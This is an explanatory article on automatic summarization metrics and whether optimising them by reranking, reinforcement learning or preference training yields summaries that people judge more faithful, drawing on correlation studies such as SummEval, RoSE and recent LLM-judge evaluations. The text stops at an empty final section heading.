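# Do gains from optimising summarization metrics carry over to human-judged faithfulness?

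## Background: the metrics, the ways to optimise them and the meaning of faithfulness

In automatic summarization, a computer program writes a short version of a longer document. Researchers compare summarizers mostly with automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score a summary, because paying people to read thousands of documents is slow and expensive. The best-known metric, ROUGE, dates from the early 2000s and counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. Many newer metrics compare the summary with the source document instead.

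Developers can optimise a metric score as well as report it. They can generate several summaries of one document and keep the highest-scoring one, or train the summarizer until its output scores well. Both methods raise the score, but a person who compares the old and new summaries with the source may not find fewer unsupported claims in the new one. This depends partly on which texts the metric compares.

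### What faithfulness is

A summary is faithful if its source document supports every claim in it. Many papers call this property factual consistency. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, call it factuality, and define it as containing only statements that the source text entails. An invented news item will serve for examples:

The town council voted on Monday to close the Elm Street library next month because the roof is unsafe. The books will go to a school.

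A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false. If an article says the council voted on Monday when it voted on Tuesday, a faithful summary will repeat the error. A summary that adds correct background missing from the document is unfaithful even though it is true, and *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as "accurate but inconsistent". *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example, in which a model summarising a news article about a candidate for mayor of London correctly gave the election year as 2016, though the article never mentions the year.

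Faithfulness also differs from informativeness, which Yuan and colleagues define as how well a summary captures the key ideas of the source. "The books will go to a school" is faithful to the item above but leaves out the main news. Fluency is also a separate quality. "The town will close the Elm Street school next month" is wrong even though it is good English, and "library Elm Street shut, roof not safe" is faithful despite its poor grammar.

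These distinctions are easy to lose in practice. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses ChatGPT in one comparison to pick the better of two summaries. ChatGPT is told to choose the one that better covers the article's most important points, and to consider faithfulness only if neither summary is good. A summary could easily win because it is more informative, even if it is no more faithful.

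Maynez and colleagues divide unfaithful content into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error takes terms from the document but misrepresents what the document says about them, sometimes contradicting it. For example, one summarizer called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when the article presents him as a likely candidate. An extrinsic error adds material that the reader cannot infer from the document, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician named Zac. Paraphrases and sound inferences are not errors of either kind.

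Extrinsic additions can be true, and Maynez and colleagues argued that true ones are acceptable in a summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. The question mattered little for the models of 2020, since over 90% of the extrinsic additions in the study were erroneous. It matters more for a model with wide and mostly accurate knowledge, whose additions will often be correct but still unfaithful.

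### Metrics that compare a summary with a reference

ROUGE compares a summary $S$ with a reference $R$, a summary that a person wrote for the same document. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. The number of matches counts each n-gram as often as it occurs in both texts:

$$m_n=\sum_{g}\min\big(\mathrm{count}_S(g),\,\mathrm{count}_R(g)\big)$$

Dividing $m_n$ by the number of n-grams in the summary gives precision $P_n$, and dividing it by the number in the reference gives recall $R_n$. ROUGE-1 (single words) and ROUGE-2 (pairs) combine the two:

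$$\text{ROUGE-}n=\frac{2P_nR_n}{P_n+R_n}$$

ROUGE-L has the same form, but it replaces $m_n$ with the length of the longest common subsequence and counts both divisors in words. This subsequence is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE began as a recall measure, but *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes the F1 form above as the most common variant. None of these formulas uses the source document.

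Suppose the ten-word reference for the library item is "The town will close the Elm Street library next month". Candidate A is "An unsafe roof is forcing the Elm Street library to shut", and candidate B is "The town will close the Elm Street school next month". The item supports everything in A, but B gives the wrong building.

| | Candidate A (faithful) | Candidate B (false detail) |
|---|---|---|
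| Words in candidate | 11 | 10 |
| Words shared with reference | 4 (the, Elm, Street, library) | 9 (all but "school") |
| Precision, recall | 4/11, 4/10 | 9/10, 9/10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Shared word pairs | 3 | 7 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Longest common subsequence | 4 | 9 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.38 | 0.90 |

A developer who picks candidates by ROUGE will pick B every time, because B loses only one match in ten for its false word, while A loses six for its wording and its choice of what to mention. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same problem by adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver", which reverses the meaning, yet the two versions have a ROUGE-1 of 0.93.

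BERTScore softens the matching. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, wanted a metric that would recognise a paraphrase. Their example is the reference "people like foreign cars", for which exact matching gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. The matching is greedy: several tokens may pair with the same partner. With $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the reference's token vectors and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for the candidate's, all of length one,

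$$R_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j,\qquad P_{\text{BERT}}=\frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j}\max_{i}\ \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$$

and the F1 score combines them as in ROUGE. Raw values bunch together in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version, $(R-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. Rescaling leaves rankings alone but stretches differences, so a gain of one point can mean different things in two papers.

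Soft matching helps with candidate A, since "shut" now gets credit for matching "close". It probably doesn't help with B, because schools and libraries are both public buildings and the two words appear in similar sentences. The swap may lower B's score even less than it does under ROUGE, where it counts as one full miss.

### BARTScore and its directions

BARTScore rests on another idea. BART is a pretrained model that takes one text as input and generates another, assigning a probability to every token as it goes. The score of a text $y$ given a text $x$ is the average log-probability of its tokens:

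$$\text{BARTScore}(x\rightarrow y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Yuan and colleagues write the formula as a weighted sum in which every token has the same weight. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) presents it as the average shown here.

The meaning of a BARTScore depends on which texts are used as $x$ and $y$. Yuan and colleagues call the source-to-summary direction "faithfulness", and it measures how likely BART is to generate the summary from the document. They call the reference-to-summary direction "precision" and the summary-to-reference direction "recall", and they average these two for an F score. Only the source-to-summary direction compares the summary with the source, so a gain in BARTScore is hard to interpret without knowing the direction.

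Even in the source-to-summary direction, a summary can be probable without being supported by the source. Yuan and colleagues also use this score for coherence and fluency, so a smoother sentence can raise it without any change in the claims. Averaging over tokens also reduces the effect of a single error. A ten-token summary in which nine tokens have probability 0.5 and the false one has 0.01 scores −1.08. A faithful summary in less predictable words, with every token at 0.3, scores lower, at −1.20.

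### Metrics that check a summary against its source

*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) sorts source-based metrics into four families: entailment, question answering, specially trained checkers and prompted language models.

Entailment metrics use a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Most such classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences and can fail on whole documents. In an example from Laban and colleagues, the classifier gave a 0.91 probability that a summary followed from the article, although the summary's third sentence was unsupported. SummaC instead scores every document sentence against every summary sentence, keeps the highest score for each summary sentence, and averages those scores. In the same example, the highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. A second version of SummaC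 replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores. The approach is still in use. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scores 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by the fraction of sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5.

Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the source, and score how well the answers agree. QAGS, introduced by Wang and colleagues, uses 20 questions per summary. In one of their examples, a question generated from the summary of a rugby report is who scored his first try of the season. The answer is Kevin Sinfield according to the summary but Joel Moon according to the report.

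Trained checkers, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, are models built for this one job. Enough realistic errors to train on are hard to find, so *MiniCheck* (2024) generates them. GPT-4 writes a document in which a claim follows only from two sentences combined, then rewrites it without one of them, so that the claim is no longer supported. A model with 770 million parameters learns to label claims as supported or unsupported from about 14,000 such examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. It costs about 400 times less to run than GPT-4 did, which matters when an optimisation procedure has to score every candidate.

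LLM judges are language models prompted with the source, the summary and an instruction to assess consistency. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) was an early test of this approach. Its judge generally outperformed earlier metrics but tended to favour candidates with similar wording and sometimes reasoned incorrectly. Newer judges often split a text into single claims and report the fraction they find supported.

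LLM judges' scores can mix faithfulness to the source with truth, sometimes by design. The judge prompt in *HalluScan* (2026) says to check each claim against the given context "and general knowledge", so a true but unsupported addition may pass. This can also happen against instructions. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini Wikipedia articles that had been altered to state falsehoods. It scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with only 0.2% when the articles were unaltered. The rate is low, but source-based metrics are meant to avoid this error.

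### How developers optimise a metric

Reranking leaves the summarizer as it is. The developer generates a pool of candidates $C_1,\dots,C_m$ for one document and outputs the one with the highest score on a metric $\mu$:

$$C^*=\arg\max_{C_i}\ \mu(C_i)$$

A source-based metric can choose among candidate summaries directly, but ROUGE needs a reference, which a new document lacks, so the developer trains a second model to predict which candidate ROUGE would favour. *SummaReranker* (Ravaut, Joty and Chen, 2022) tested such a model on CNN/DailyMail, a standard news dataset. The usual output of PEGASUS, a leading summarizer of the time, scored 44.2 on ROUGE-1 (here on a scale of 0 to 100). Always choosing the best of 60 candidates would have scored 57.7, known as the oracle score, and the trained reranker reached 47.2. The pool therefore held summaries far closer to the references than the one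 PEGASUS ranked first, but the reranker achieved only 3.0 points of the possible 13.5-point gain.

Reinforcement learning changes the summarizer itself. The model samples a summary $y$ of document $x$, the metric gives it a reward $r(y)$, and training moves the model's parameters along $(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x)$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. Summaries that score above the baseline become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, list a 2018 summarizer trained partly on a ROUGE-L reward, and Laban and colleagues cite others with rewards from question answering or entailment. Maynez and colleagues remarked in 2020 that the work on entailment and question-answering rewards had not evaluated whether these rewards made summaries more faithful. Metric rewards are still in use, and *Robust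 Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes medical summarizers trained on an F1 score over matched keywords and entities. The reward is F1 because recall alone would favour notes that include as many medical terms as possible, whereas F1 also includes precision, which penalises terms that don't match.

Preference training needs only comparisons. For each document the metric picks a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$ from two candidates, and the model learns to raise the probability of the winner relative to the loser. In the common method called direct preference optimisation the loss is

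$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_0$ is the model before training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss holds the new model to the old one. The loss uses the metric's verdict and ignores its margin, so a pair that the metric got backwards teaches the wrong lesson at full strength. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* starts from this weakness and draws its preferences from several metrics instead of one.

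Minimum Bayes risk decoding goes back to choosing among candidates, but without a reference and without a trained reranker. It outputs the candidate most similar on average to the others:

$$C^*=\arg\max_{C_i}\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq i}u(C_i,C_j)$$

The similarity $u$ is usually a reference-based metric such as ROUGE or BERTScore, with each of the other candidates used in turn as the reference. This rule tends to filter out errors that appear in only one candidate, but it tends to keep errors that most candidates share because the formula doesn't use the source.

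### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

The older experiments mostly use two collections of news articles with reference summaries, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail has about 312,000 articles, averaging 767 words. It began as a question-answering dataset, and its references are bullet-point highlights by the sites' editors, joined into summaries of about 55 words. XSum has 226,711 BBC articles averaging 415 words, each with a one-sentence summary of about 23 words. The summary is the article's original opening sentence, and the source is the rest of the article.

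XSum uses the journalist's opening sentence as the reference summary and gives the model the rest of the article, so the reference is not a summary of the text the model receives. The opening sentence often includes a first name or a date that the rest of the article does not repeat. Because this caused problems for human raters, Wang and colleagues put the sentence back into the article before asking whether summaries were consistent with it.

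To measure the extent of the problem, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators per summary read 500 XSum articles and mark every unsupported span in the references and in the output of four summarizers. Counting only words that all three had marked, 76.9% of the human-written references contained unsupported content. Extrinsic content appeared in 73.1% of references and intrinsic errors in 7.4%. Much of the unsupported content is presumably true, since the journalists knew their stories, but it is still unfaithful to the article.

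A summarizer that reproduced every XSum reference exactly would have a perfect ROUGE score, but about three in four of its summaries would be unfaithful. The models of 2020 were already close to that rate. BERTS2S, which had the highest ROUGE of the four models compared, produced unsupported content in 73.1% of its summaries. It was also the most faithful of the four, so up to that point higher ROUGE had accompanied more faithful output. But 64.1% of its summaries contained extrinsic material, compared with 73.1% of the references, a statistically significant difference. Moving such a model still closer to the references therefore means teaching it to add more extrinsic material.

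CNN/DailyMail is cleaner but still contains flawed references. Fabbri and colleagues quote one reference summary that ends by inviting the reader to click for the latest Manchester United news. Expert raters gave it 2 out of 5 for consistency with its article.

Summarization systems no longer make errors at the rates seen in 2020. Current language models write good summaries without training on XSum, and *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* reports that an LLM judge classed only 0.08% of the best system's claims on one test set as hallucinated. But the XSum references have not changed, so ROUGE and BERTScore on that dataset still measure closeness to them.

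## What correlation studies predict about optimised summaries

Researchers usually validate a metric by correlating its scores with human judgements of the same summaries. Under some assumptions, a correlation also predicts how much faithfulness improves when a developer uses the metric to choose among candidate summaries. This requires the correlation between the metric and faithfulness among candidates for one document, which hardly any summarization study reports. Most published correlations compare different summarizers, and most concern how much important content a summary covers.

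### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model generates $n$ candidates for one document. Let $M$ be a candidate's metric score and $F$ its faithfulness, each rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one among the candidates that the model could generate for that document. If $M$ and $F$ are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$F=rM+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero, independent of $M$. Picking the candidate with the highest $M$ raises the expected value of $M$ from zero to $e_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. It does nothing to $\varepsilon$. The expected gain in faithfulness, in standard deviations, is therefore

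$$E[F_{\text{chosen}}]=r\,e_n$$

For 15 candidates, $e_n$ is about 1.74. Selecting with a metric that has $r=0.3$ then gains 0.52 standard deviations, which moves the average from the 50th percentile of candidates to about the 70th. With $r=0.05$, the gain is 0.09 standard deviations, and the average only reaches the 53rd percentile. The $r=0.3$ case is close to the 0.29 that Böhm and colleagues reported for ROUGE-1 in 2019, although their human ratings were not ratings of faithfulness.

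Suppose a person compares the chosen candidate with a random one and never answers "tie". The chosen candidate would be more faithful about 65% of the time at $r=0.3$ and about 52% at $r=0.05$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly 90 such comparisons at $r=0.3$ and more than 3,000 at $r=0.05$, so most human evaluations would miss the smaller effect.

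Larger pools help little, since going from 15 candidates to 60 raises $e_n$ only from 1.74 to 2.32. A metric with $r=0.05$ would need roughly $10^{25}$ candidates to gain as much as a metric with $r=0.3$ does from 15.

With current summarizers, the normality assumption will probably fail first. Suppose that 95% of a model's candidates contain no unsupported claim, and score each 1 if faithful and 0 if not. The standard deviation is then 0.22, so with $r=0.3$ and 15 candidates the formula predicts a gain of 0.11. But even a perfect selector could gain only 0.05, because the average score is already 0.95 and the maximum is 1.

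The formula also assumes that the candidates are independent draws. Candidates from one model often repeat each other with small changes, so 15 of them may offer no more choice than five independent ones, for which $e_n$ is 1.16. The formula further assumes that the link between metric and faithfulness is as strong at the top of the metric's range as in the middle. This assumption matters most for optimisation, since a reranker outputs only candidates from the top.

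### Which correlation a reranker needs

A reranker only compares summaries of the same document. If some documents are easier to summarise than others, a metric can correlate highly with human ratings across a whole dataset by scoring summaries of the easier documents higher, even if it can't correctly rank two summaries of the same document.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the size of this effect for LLM judges. The study used answers to chatbot prompts and reference labels for general quality, rather than summaries and faithfulness labels, but the selection problem is the same. For each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 scored four answers by Llama models. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the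 variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the labels.

Landesberg also reports recovery, the share of the gain from perfect selection that the judge achieves. In the normal model a perfect selector gains $e_n$ and the metric gains $r\,e_n$, so recovery should simply equal $r$. A second test with five judges and 500 prompts allows a check:

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
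|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

In every row, recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation and below the overall correlation. The formula therefore works tolerably well here when it uses the within-prompt correlation.

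Ties are also a problem, because when a judge gives several candidates the same top score, the choice among them is random. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a matched set of pairs, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But in a stricter test with four candidates, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

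Most of these answers came from different models or different system prompts, whereas a reranker usually chooses among samples from one model. Landesberg also tested the one-model case in a pilot with 24 prompts, using reference labels from GPT-5.2. The correlation across all answers was high, at 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The judge found the best of four candidates 27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The estimate is rough with so few prompts, but this setup is the closest to reranking summaries.

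Summarization papers report two other kinds of correlation. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, define both. Let $x_{ij}$ be the metric score and $z_{ij}$ the human score of summarizer $j$'s summary of document $i$, for $n$ documents, and let $K$ be a correlation taken across the summarizers. Then

$$K_{\text{summary}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_j\big(x_{ij},z_{ij}\big),\qquad K_{\text{system}}=K_j\Big(\frac1n\sum_i x_{ij},\ \frac1n\sum_i z_{ij}\Big)$$

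The system-level correlation is calculated from each summarizer's average scores over all documents. Averaging removes noise in single scores, so a metric can rank summarizers well and still be poor at choosing between two summaries. Bhandari and colleagues found the reverse for MoverScore, a relative of BERTScore. For systems that copy whole sentences, its correlation with human scores was 0.74 at the summary level but only 0.05 at the system level.

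The summary-level figure is more relevant to reranking because it compares summaries of the same document. But those summaries come from different summarizers, and they usually differ more than several samples from one summarizer. Suppose a metric equals faithfulness plus unrelated noise with three times the variance, so that its correlation with faithfulness is 0.5. If the standard deviation of faithfulness is half as large among one model's candidates, and the noise is unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.28. Published summary-level correlations therefore probably overstate how well a metric would work for reranking, even when the human ratings are of faithfulness.

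Many of the figures are also Kendall's $\tau$, which can't go into the formula directly. Without ties, $\tau$ is the share of pairs that the metric and humans order the same way minus the share they order differently. For normal variables, $r=\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so a $\tau$ of 0.3 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.45. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, found that validation studies differ in their correlation measures, datasets and quality of human ratings, and often reach inconsistent results.

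### ROUGE and faithfulness in SummEval

SummEval is the main older study that tests reference-based metrics against direct human ratings of faithfulness. In 2020 Fabbri and colleagues had three experts rate 16 models' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency, the paper's term for faithfulness. Inter-rater agreement among the experts was 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited large disagreements. Crowd workers rated the same summaries, but their scores barely correlated with the experts', so Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert ratings to test metrics.

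These are some of the system-level correlations with consistency, computed with 11 references per article:

| Measure | Kendall's $\tau$ with consistency |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.66 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.19 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.04 |
| Average length of copied fragments | 0.65 |
| Share of word pairs not in the article | −0.54 |

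Several metrics that never use the source score well here. Fabbri and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that it happened because most of the models wrote little in their own words. The metrics in the last two rows support this explanation. They measure copying without using a reference or checking any claim, and the length of copied fragments predicts consistency better than ROUGE-2 does. A summary that copies long passages contains few unsupported claims and also shares longer word sequences with references that stay close to the article. ROUGE-3 may therefore have ranked these systems well because it detected copying.

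Twelve of the 17 systems with published expert averages also scored near the maximum for consistency, at 4.8 or more, so many of the pairs used to compute each $\tau$ differ by a few hundredths of a point. Where the differences are large, ROUGE can favour the much less faithful system. LEAD-3, which outputs the first three sentences of the article, scored 4.98 for consistency and 36.1 on ROUGE-L, while a model trained to use new wording scored 3.27 for consistency and 37.3 on ROUGE-L.

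The favourable correlations may not hold for reranking. If they come from differences between systems that copy and systems that rewrite, they are weak evidence of how well a metric ranks candidates from one model that all copy to about the same degree.

### Correlations with content, and how they shrink for similar systems

The other large studies measured whether a summary contains the right content. Bhandari and colleagues split each reference summary into short facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1", and asked crowd workers which facts a reader could infer from the generated summary. The score is a form of recall. It does not measure faithfulness, because a summary that contains all the facts and adds a false one still gets full marks.

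These studies are still useful because they tested whether correlations hold when summaries are similar in quality, as they are when optimisation changes a summarizer only slightly. Bhandari and colleagues collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 25 leading systems of the time, 11 that extract sentences and 14 that write their own. When they kept only the best few systems from the full mix of both types, correlations fell for every metric and even became negative. ROUGE-2 was an exception among the 14 systems that write their own text, where it stayed highly correlated with content scores however few systems remained. They ran no significance tests on this comparison because it had so few data points.

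Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, instead grouped pairs of systems by the gap in their metric scores. They found from a survey of recent papers that a new system typically beat its predecessor on CNN/DailyMail by 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, so they computed $\tau$ using only pairs at most 0.5 points apart. To make the ROUGE scores precise, they calculated them on the full test set of 11,490 articles. The human scores were SummEval's relevance ratings for 16 systems and Bhandari and colleagues' content scores for 25 systems.

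Over all pairs, ROUGE-1 had a $\tau$ of 0.45 with the relevance ratings and 0.73 with the content scores, but for the close pairs these fell to 0.08 and 0.0. A $\tau$ of 0.08 means that ROUGE and the raters agreed on about 54% of pairs. BERTScore's $\tau$ on SummEval fell less steeply, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth. Deutsch and colleagues' best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement in realistic comparisons is near zero. They concluded that the higher overall figures come mostly from easy pairs 5 or 10 points apart.

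Deutsch and colleagues were cautious about this result. The closest fifth of SummEval's pairs is only about 24 pairs, and the human rankings are also unstable, since rankings from two random samples of articles have a $\tau$ of at most about 0.85 with each other. Deliberate optimisation can also move ROUGE by much more than 0.5 points. The reranker that Ravaut and colleagues trained gained 3.0 points, which is outside the range where the correlation vanished. However, Deutsch and colleagues compared systems whose ROUGE scores differed for varied reasons, many of which would also make a summary better for readers. A gain from selecting for ROUGE may not have the same causes.

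In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in a larger dataset, the RoSE benchmark. They again split references into single facts and had crowd workers check which facts each summary contained. This produced about 22,000 summary-level scores for 28 systems on three datasets, with an inter-rater agreement of 0.76. The scores measure salience, meaning whether a summary includes the important information. ROUGE-1 recall correlated with them at a system-level $\tau$ of 0.79 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.71 on XSum, but the summary-level values were only 0.47 and 0.29.

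Liu and colleagues then sorted the 66 pairs of CNN/DailyMail systems into six groups by the gap in their human scores. ROUGE-1 ordered every pair correctly in the three groups with the widest gaps. In the group with the narrowest gaps, it ordered 6 of 11 pairs correctly ($\tau$ = 0.09), and ROUGE-2, BERTScore and BARTScore each ordered 5 correctly. Unlike Deutsch and colleagues, they grouped pairs by human scores, and some loss of agreement is inevitable when those scores hardly differ. Still, the two results together make it unwise to treat a small metric gain as a gain in content, let alone in faithfulness.

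Liu and colleagues also had workers score how well summaries of 100 articles covered the important information, showing them the source article but not the reference. ROUGE-1 F1 had a $\tau$ of −0.21 with these ratings, compared with 0.84 when workers judged summaries against the reference. The raters were not judging faithfulness, so the negative value is not evidence that ROUGE conflicts with it. They seem to have mostly scored how much they liked a summary, and to have liked long ones. Their system averages had a correlation of 0.93 with scores that workers gave without seeing the article, and 0.88 with summary length.

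### What ROUGE and BERTScore match

*Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (Deutsch and Roth, 2021) may help explain why agreement disappears between similar summaries. It examines which words produce the scores. ROUGE-1 and BERTScore both pair words in the summary with words in the reference, so Deutsch and Roth could check whether the words in each pair belonged to phrases that express the same fact. Experts had already marked such phrases in summaries from 2008 and 2009 evaluation campaigns. On the 2008 data, pairs with the same marked fact contributed on average 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of the BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, because Deutsch and Roth used the most favourable pairing where several were possible.

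They repeated the analysis on CNN/DailyMail with grammar in place of expert marks. Matches on a verb together with its subject or object, their stand-in for information, contributed 6.7% of ROUGE-1 and 3.2% of BERTScore. Matches on nouns, names and other topic words contributed 75% and 59%, and common words such as "the" also contributed a great deal. (One match can count in several categories.)

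A metric that matches topics can still correlate with content scores. In the same study, ROUGE-1 had a summary-level correlation of 0.59 with the experts' content scores, presumably because bad summaries often drift off topic or miss a topic entirely. But a competent model's candidate summaries for one article are all on topic, so their topic matches are nearly constant and their scores differ largely because of wording. This would explain the low correlations for similar systems, and it suggests that the relevant $r$ for ROUGE and faithfulness is closer to 0.05 than to the figures in SummEval, though none of these studies measured it.

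### Source-based metrics

Metrics that check a summary against its source ought to do better, and on the whole they do. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five of them in detail on 11 datasets in which people had labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document. The human quality here is faithfulness itself. For each text-generating system they compared the error rate that people found with the rate that the metric predicted. Six of the resulting test sets had outputs from six systems with reasonably different error rates, and for these they computed rank correlations, adding AlignScore to the comparison. Two of the six consist of news summaries:

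| Metric | $\tau$, CNN/DailyMail summaries | $\tau$, recent news summaries | Average $\tau$, six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Six systems form 15 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.87 means one pair is in the wrong order and 0.47 means four are. These are good results for ranking systems, but Godbole and Jia warn that six systems are too few for a reliable correlation. They relied more on a test of whether a metric finds a significant difference between two systems exactly when the human labels show one. On average, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%. No metric reversed a difference that was significant in the human labels, so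 all of these errors were false alarms or missed differences.

When a metric finds differences between systems that human labels don't support, developers optimising against it can mistake them for progress. One test set has six systems' summaries of broadcast interviews. According to the human labels, between 18.6% and 20.4% of each system's claims were unsupported, and no two systems differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless found significant differences in 5 of the 15 pairs. It predicted an error rate of 6.3% for one system, which made that system look by far the most faithful, but the human-labelled rate was 19.2%. The same system had the highest share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim according to people (49%) and the lowest according to GPT-4 Turbo (19%). The differences between systems in the human labels may be partly noise, but a developer relying on GPT-4 Turbo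 would have reported a large improvement.

Some metrics also overestimate error rates, while others underestimate them. On the same interviews, the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck predicted that about a third of claims were unsupported, far above the human figure, although it was about as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo. On a set of older CNN/DailyMail summaries, GPT-4 Turbo rated 71% of the unfaithful summaries as faithful. A reranker cannot filter out errors that its metric misses. The biases also vary from system to system, as the interview example shows, so they can distort rankings in a way that a constant bias would not.

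One cause is that the metrics are affected by how closely a claim's wording matches the source. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by the share of each claim's word pairs that also occur in the source. Among summary claims with the highest overlap, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported ones, and among claims with the lowest overlap, they rejected many that were supported. This resembles the SummEval result, except that these metrics do take the source as input. Such a metric may well score a candidate that copies a sentence but gets a detail wrong above one that paraphrases correctly.

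### Summaries by newer models

Most of these correlations come from old systems. SummEval's models date from 2017 to 2019, and the newest models in the datasets that Godbole and Jia used, such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, came out in 2023. More recent work covers current models but rarely reports a correlation with faithfulness on their output alone. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) tests 14 metrics on seven datasets and reports that SummaC agreed best with human ratings of factual consistency, with a $\tau$ of 0.65 on SummEval and 0.70 on scientific papers. The SummEval figure again comes from the old systems, and the study found that such metrics generalised poorly to specialised domains.

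*References Matter* (2025) reports new human ratings, on SummEval's four qualities, of summaries that Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and two smaller models wrote for 48 documents. Raters scored GPT-4o's summaries highest on consistency but lowest on coherence and relevance, and least often picked them as the best. A metric that correlates well with overall preference could therefore correlate negatively with faithfulness across these models.

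The largest recent comparison is *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), which ranks 28 language models using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the fact-checker. Three runs over 8,400 summaries produced almost the same scores, two other judges largely agreed, and the fact-checker agreed closely with human annotators on 120 summaries. The validation is encouraging, but 120 summaries from 20 models is only about six per model, too few to confirm the ranking. Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems, because language models may miss the same errors.

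Other metrics agree less. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), no model came first on all four factuality metrics applied to recent summaries. These metrics check claims against external knowledge, so they measure truth more than faithfulness, but developers who optimised different ones could still end up with different models. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) comes closest to testing how well metrics select summaries, because it measures how often a metric picks the better of two summaries as well as correlation. It finds that recall-based metrics do not capture faithfulness.

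### What selection adds to the picture

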